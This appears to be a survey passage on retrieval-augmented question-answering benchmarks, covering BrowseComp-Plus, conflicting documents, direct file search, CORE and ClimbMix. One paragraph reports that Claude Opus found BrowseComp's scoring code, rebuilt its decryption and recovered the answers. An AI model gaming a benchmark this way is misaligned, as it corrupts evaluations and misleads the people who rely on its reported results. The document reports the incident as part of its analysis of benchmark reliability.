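5. A language model then checks the number of steps, the correctness of the answer and whether the passages are necessary and sufficient.

Partly unanswerable questions are closer to what happens in practice, where a company may have last year's figures but not this year's. A useful response would give last year's figures and explain that this year's are missing, but a model that can only answer or refuse can't do this.

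The pipeline produced 3,048 CRUMQs. Systems using Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave acceptable responses to 23% to 28% of them, compared with 28% to 67% of questions from an earlier method. The systems also gave the expected answer to 12% to 19% of the CRUMQs, so some of them were answerable. A model may have known the answer, or the collection may have contained it in a passage outside the top ten.

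The researchers also repeated the test for disconnected reasoning that Trivedi and colleagues developed, this time giving the models all the documents. Disconnected reasoning could account for at most 23.6% of the models' performance on CRUMQs, compared with up to 96.7% on MultiHop-RAG. However, even with all the evidence, the best answer score was 31.9 on CRUMQs, compared with 84.4 on MultiHop-RAG. The CRUMQs questions may be very hard, but some may also be faulty, since the researchers checked only a subset by hand.

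### Refusing when documents conflict

Won and colleagues separate missing evidence from conflicting evidence in their system, Sieve and Sage. The Sieve is a small classifier that looks for misleading documents. If it finds any, the system declines to answer. Otherwise the documents go to the Sage, a language model trained to answer or to report that the evidence is missing.

Their experiments on medical questions from MedQA show why they wanted a filter. An ordinary language model answered 20 of 57 questions correctly (35.09%) with suitable documents, and 13 (22.81%) after the researchers made one document in each set conflicting. With so few questions, the size of the effect is uncertain, but conflicting documents also lowered accuracy on the other four datasets, by 3 to 16 points.

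On the full MedQA test of 491 questions, Sieve and Sage gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 for an earlier system trained to abstain. Sieve and Sage did slightly worse on answerable questions, with coverage of 86.2% compared with 91.4% for the earlier system, and selective accuracy of 46.0% compared with 50.9%.

The overall accuracy of 68.2% is lower than a system could score by refusing every question. Only 116 of the questions were answerable under the researchers' definition, so refusing them all would score 76% if either kind of refusal counted. The researchers also report Macro-F1, which avoids this problem by averaging separate scores for answerable, unanswerable and misleading sets. Sieve and Sage scored 0.766 on this measure, against 0.367 for the earlier system.

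Whether a model should refuse to answer when documents conflict is also debatable. Every misleading set in this test includes a document with the correct answer, and a model that identified it and answered correctly would lose marks. Won and colleagues show that many of these answers can be recovered. When the Sieve flagged a set, they removed each of its five documents in turn until they found a version without a conflict, then passed that version to the Sage. Accuracy on 113 flagged questions rose from 24.7% to 86.7%. The method could fail if only one document supports the right answer, because removing that document would also end the conflict.

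### Following the documents or the truth

Benchmarks differ in how they score a model that repeats a wrong value from a document, so the same response could pass one test and fail another. In the placeholder test of Tan and colleagues, a model is scored as correct if it repeats whatever value the document contains, even if it would give a different one from memory. *How faithful are RAG models* describes a test that counts repeating a wrong value as a failure. The test changes the answers in documents about subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, with errors ranging from subtle to blatant. Across its more than 1,200 questions, models including GPT-4o often adopt the wrong content.

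There are good reasons to reward models for following the documents. A test with changed facts can separate reading from memory only if it rewards answers based on the documents. In ordinary use, the documents may be newer than the model's training data or contain private information, and a model that trusted its memory over such documents would be of little use.

People usually want a true answer, and a wrong document can make a model less accurate than it would be with no documents. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on FaithEval, a set of questions with one correct answer and inconsistent documents. The model scored 31.0% from memory and 21.0% when it read the documents. In medicine, repeating a false dosage from a document could be dangerous.

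Much of the dispute comes from leaving the task unclear. A model asked what a document states is correct to give the document's value, even if that value is false. But if the model is asked for the right dosage and has good reason to doubt the document, it should not simply repeat what the document says. A benchmark should make the task clear, and test fictional or private facts separately from facts that a model could reasonably check against its memory.

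A single reference answer also can't account for a response that gives the document's value and warns that it looks wrong, which is often the most useful response. Qwen2.5 14B did this with the planted *Jersey Shore* date in Abbas and colleagues' editing test, and a test that scored factual truth might have marked its answer wrong. Counting warnings separately would distinguish a model that noticed the error from one that only copied it.

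## Finding the documents in a large collection

A set of documents can also lack the answer because the search missed it. When a model has to search a large collection, its wrong answer can look the same whether it never found a gold document or found one and misread it.

The risk of missing something grows with the number of documents a question needs. If a search finds each of three needed documents with probability 0.9, independently, the chance of finding all three is

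0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. Suppose the model answers correctly 95% of the time when it has all three documents and never otherwise. It then gets 69% of questions right, and search causes 27 of the 31 points it loses.

In practice, misses are rarely independent, because some questions are harder to search for than others. If a search has a 90% chance of finding each of three needed documents, its chance of finding all three can range from 70%, if it never misses two at once, to 90%, if it always misses all three together. Average recall, the share of needed documents found, is 90% in every case, so it doesn't show how often the model had all the documents it needed.

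With a fixed collection and known gold documents, a tester can separate errors in finding documents from errors in using them. The search log records which gold documents the search returned. The tester can also give the model only the gold evidence, as with HotpotQA, to see which errors remain without a search. Changing the retriever while keeping the same model shows how much the search method affects the results.

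Live web search doesn't allow this. Pages change, search companies don't disclose how they rank results, and recall can't be calculated without a fixed list of relevant documents. An agent may also find the benchmark's answers online. In *Projecting BrowseComp-Plus onto ClimbMix*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe this happening with BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions that OpenAI published in 2025. Claude Opus found the code for scoring the test, rebuilt its decryption method and recovered the answers from a copy of the dataset.

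### BrowseComp-Plus

In August 2025, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues) added a fixed collection of documents to BrowseComp. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions whose short answers are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for the title of a paper, published before June 2023, that covers cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of its three authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another has a PhD. The answer is a paper on the science of bread.

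BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so Chen and colleagues had to find the documents themselves.

1. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and had it search the web for pages supporting each clue. It produced no usable evidence for 124 questions.
2. A program downloaded the pages. The researchers dropped another 137 questions because at least one page had an invented address or would not download, which left 1,005.
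3. Fourteen university students spent more than 400 hours checking the evidence. They marked the text that supported each clue and judged whether a person could answer the whole question from the documents. If not, they searched for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.
4. To find hard negatives, GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries. A Google search service returned up to 100 results for each, and the researchers downloaded those pages too.

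After Chen and colleagues removed duplicates, the collection had 100,195 documents with an average length of about 5,200 words. Each question has an average of 76 hard negatives and 6.1 "evidence documents". Chen and colleagues reserve the term "gold" for the evidence documents that contain the final answer, an average of 2.9 per question. A document can contain the answer without stating it. For example, a web page listing someone's seven papers contains the answer to how many papers they have published.

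#### The scores in 2025

Each search returned five documents, each cut to its first 512 tokens. The table compares BM25, the keyword method, with embedding search using Qwen3-Embedding-8B. All figures are percentages. The last two columns compare the model's citations with the annotators' list.

| Model | Search | Correct answers | Gold documents found | Citations that are gold | Gold documents cited |
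|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | BM25 | 55.9 | 61.7 | 71.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5 | Embedding | 70.1 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 62.3 |
| o3 | BM25 | 49.3 | 56.6 | 86.7 | 51.0 |
| o3 | Embedding | 63.5 | 73.2 | 91.8 | 56.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | BM25 | 15.5 | 23.0 | 35.1 | 22.3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Embedding | 36.1 | 50.8 | 58.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | BM25 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 37.0 | 16.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Embedding | 35.4 | 36.9 | 58.5 | 28.2 |
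| Qwen3-32B | BM25 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Embedding | 10.4 | 7.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 |

Switching to a different retriever raised GPT-5's accuracy by 14 points and more than doubled the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. Citations also improved, and GPT-5 made slightly fewer searches, 21.7 per question instead of 23.2.

The share of gold documents found still depends on the model, because the model writes the queries. When Chen and colleagues used the full question as a single BM25 query, the top 1,000 results contained only 13.7% of the gold documents. GPT-5 wrote its own queries for BM25 and found 61.7%, although its searches, about 23 of them, returned at most about 116 results in total.

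Given all the gold documents and no others, GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of questions correctly, and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. The gap between the models grew from 10 points to 25 when they had to search with embeddings. Most of GPT-4.1's errors therefore came from the search stage, but not all of these were failures to find a document. For 13.5% of questions, no gold document contains the answer in its first 512 tokens, so a search could return the right document, which recall counts as found, without showing the answer. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its accuracy from 35.4% to 43.6%.

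Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) add in the conference version of their paper that GPT-5 scored 59.9% with Google's search service. This is lower than its score with embedding search on the fixed collection, but the result alone doesn't show whether Google missed the right pages, the pages had changed, or GPT-5 misread them.

### Searching the files directly

In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (May 2026), Li, Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that searches the document files without a search index. It uses command-line tools such as grep, which finds every line containing a given string or pattern. The agent can look for files that mention two names, read a few lines around a match and use a new name from those lines in its next search.

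Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 80.0% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions this way, compared with 69.0% using embedding search, and the cost fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The direct version ran in Claude Code, a more elaborate agent program than the benchmark's standard one, so the two setups differed in more than the index.

Only direct search succeeded on 176 questions, and only embedding search succeeded on 76. Of those 176, embedding search had returned none of the gold documents for 34, some for 83 and all for 59. Li and colleagues conclude that direct search helps mainly because the agent makes better use of the evidence it finds.

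The 59 cases are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The paper reports that questions usually have one to four gold documents, which suggests that it counts only those containing the final answer, so the agent may not have found other documents it needed. A document also counted as found even if the agent saw only an extract.

A test of the small model GPT-5.4 nano on 100 questions provides stronger support. With embedding search, the model found 56.7% of the gold documents on average and answered 45 questions correctly. With direct search, it found only 28.0% but answered 73 correctly, so accuracy can rise while recall falls. Direct search found at least one gold document for 70 questions, close to the 74 for embedding search, and it gave the model much shorter extracts relative to the length of each document.

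Direct search gets much harder as the collection grows, because a broad command has to scan every file, which an index avoids. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on 100 questions fell by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, the average number of tool calls had risen from 38.5 to 122.4, and 20 runs had reached the limit on calls. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) extends the test to a million documents and tries a compromise in which the agent directly searches only a limited subset of the collection.

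### CORE

CORE keeps the index but shows the agent less text. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, published this system in November 2026. It splits documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens, and an embedding search selects 300 candidates. A reranker then compares every token of the query with every token of each passage:

passage score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (hᵢ · vⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the vector of query token i and vⱼ is the vector of passage token j. Each query token contributes the score of its best match in the passage. CORE keeps the ten highest-scoring passages, usually from ten different documents, and applies the same formula to about 20 overlapping segments of each. It gives the agent only the highest-scoring segment. The agent can request more text around any earlier extract, and CORE replaces repeated extracts with short references.

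The table shows CORE's results on three collections. BrowseComp-Wikipedia has 232 questions from BrowseComp that Wikipedia can answer. ClimbMix is web text that NVIDIA compiled for training language models, and its 57 questions come from BrowseComp-Plus. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, then the percentage of labelled relevant documents found.

| Model | BrowseComp-Plus, 100,000 documents | BrowseComp-Wikipedia, 6 million | ClimbMix, 553 million |
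|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9 / 94.5 | 51.3 / 57.9 | 68.4 / 20.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.1 / 83.2 | 34.1 / 39.0 | 35.1 / 9.8 |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B | 80.1 / 85.4 | 28.5 / 35.6 | 45.6 / 11.5 |

On the original collection, GPT-5.4 now scores slightly above the 93.5% that GPT-4.1 reached when given the gold documents. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, scores 87.1%, compared with 10.4% for Qwen3-32B in 2025. Comparisons across years are approximate because the judges differ. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, Vuong and colleagues used GPT-5.5, and the official BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard now gives priority to an open judge, Qwen3-32B.

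CORE accounts for only part of this progress. With OpenResearcher, an earlier open-source system using the same passage index, GPT-5.4 already reached 91.5%. In a separate comparison using the Tongyi model, accuracy was 62.6% with embedding search alone, 70.8% after adding the reranker and short extracts, and 80.1% with the full system. Vuong and colleagues credit the first gain to "more relevant, compact snippets", but the test doesn't separate the effect of choosing better passages from that of shortening them.

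### Moving the questions to 553 million documents

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues created the ClimbMix test in August 2026 by a method they call projection. They kept a BrowseComp-Plus question only if ClimbMix already contained the evidence for it, and they added no documents to the collection.

An AI agent divided each question into single facts, typically five to eight, and searched ClimbMix for a document stating each one. It judged 326 of the 830 questions answerable. For 65 of these, it found support for every fact in the question, including facts not needed to identify the answer. The researchers then checked these 65 by hand and removed eight, leaving 57.

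Many rejected questions were still answerable. One describes the film *12th Fail*, which is based on a book. ClimbMix supports every clue except that the book's author was born between 1960 and 1980. The question failed even though the other clues identify the film. Another passed the automatic checks but failed the manual one. It describes a writer who was running a diagnostic clinic as of May 2017. ClimbMix confirms the job, but none of the documents the agent found gives that date.

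Projection gives good assurance that documents in the collection support every fact in the remaining questions, and that nobody added those documents for the test. A separate agent answered all the questions correctly when given the supporting documents.

Projection discards 93% of the questions, and the 57 that remain are not a random sample of the original 830. A fact has to be fairly well documented to appear in a collection that wasn't built for the question, and models are more likely to remember such facts. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 70.2% of the 57 questions closed-book, compared with 46.1% of all 830. The projection agent also relied on keyword search and knew the answers in advance, so projection may favour questions whose evidence is easy to find by keyword.

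#### What the drop in recall means

Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tested the same 57 questions on both collections using keyword search. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 80.7%, and its recall fell from 84.3% to 21.4%. They conclude that the main difficulty on ClimbMix is finding the evidence.

However, the recall figures make the change look larger than it is. ClimbMix has an average of 117 labelled documents per question, because many web pages state the same fact, while BrowseComp-Plus has about six. Suppose a question needs four facts, each stated in 30 different documents. An agent that finds one document for each fact has all the evidence it needs, but its recall is 4 ÷ 120, or 3.3%. A better measure is the share of facts for which the agent found at least one supporting document, and Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues recommend a measure of this kind.

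GPT-5.6 Sol's drop in accuracy is also only three questions, from 49 correct to 46, and the model answers 40 correctly without any documents. Gemma 4 31B gives better evidence that the larger collection is harder, because it answers only one of the 57 questions without documents and its correct answers fell from 15 to 9. Small numbers also limit the CORE comparison, where GPT-5.4's 12-point lead over OpenResearcher on ClimbMix is a difference of seven questions.

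A later version of the project expands the test to 423 questions from four datasets, including 204 from HotpotQA. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 34 of them incorrectly when it had to search. When the researchers gave it the labelled documents for those 34 questions, it answered 32 correctly. This suggests most of its errors came from the search stage, although a second attempt at searching might also have corrected some of them.

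### Whether the collection resembles a real search

The hard negatives in BrowseComp-Plus are real web pages, but the collection as a whole doesn't resemble the web. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues object that its builders chose both the evidence and the distractors for particular questions, so its mix of topics and writing styles isn't natural.

The hard negatives also come from queries that GPT-4o wrote in advance. An agent on the live web may pursue a wrong idea that none of those queries covers and find many pages that seem to confirm it. In the fixed collection, an agent with the same idea may find no such pages, which makes the mistake easier to notice.

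Chen and colleagues tested whether collection size affects the results by adding educational web pages, for a total of 9,771,311 documents. They describe this as roughly 10 times the original size, but it is about 98 times. Embedding search still beat keyword search, and they conclude that the original collection is large enough, but for Qwen3-32B the advantage of embedding search fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. They also ran complete agents only with Qwen3-32B and SearchR1-32B, which never scored above about 10%. Direct file search lost much of its accuracy at just four times the original size, which is stronger evidence that the best method on 100,000 documents may not be the best on a larger collection.

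#### Documents nobody labelled

BrowseComp-Plus may also contain false negatives. Chen and colleagues describe removing duplicates from the hard negatives, but they don't describe checking whether any contain evidence. When they added the educational pages, they counted them all as irrelevant, though they acknowledged that some might not be.

The later ClimbMix project shows how easily even extensive labelling can miss evidence. After the main round of labelling, 41,312 of the documents retrieved by the tested agents were still unlabelled, counting a document once for each question. Filtering these with a set of rules left 4,403 that might support a needed fact, and 3,102 of those (70%) did.

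*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) provides indirect evidence that unlabelled documents supporting the answers are uncommon or hard to find in BrowseComp-Plus. It removed all the labelled gold documents from the index and tested six models. On average, the models answered only 6.2% of questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. If many unlabelled documents had supported the answers, the models should have done better. The test is weaker evidence about unlabelled documents that support just one step.

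### Questions that models already know

The same six models averaged 26.1% closed-book, so searching without the gold documents made them much less accurate. *LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents guess from memory and search mainly to confirm their guesses. More than half of the agents' queries were based on information that first appeared in their own reasoning rather than in a search result. The drop is not necessarily a fault, though, because the test also counts abstaining for lack of evidence as wrong.

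High closed-book scores don't prove that the questions leaked into training, because a model may have learned the underlying facts from ordinary web pages and worked out the answers from them. Both have a similar effect on a search test, since the model can answer without finding the documents.

The problem is much greater for some models than for others. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 46.1% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions closed-book, while Gemma 4 31B answered 0.8% and the Tongyi model 4.6%. The Tongyi model's 80.1% with CORE is therefore strong evidence that it searched successfully. GPT-5.4's 94.9% is harder to interpret without a closed-book score for the same model. Its search returned nearly all the evidence (94.5% recall), but the model may not have used it.

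*LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 human-written questions about obscure events from the 90 days before the benchmark was built, to keep models from answering from memory. Every model tested scored below 2% without search, and scores with search were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp. Human searchers needed similar effort for both sets, which suggests that the new questions are not simply harder.
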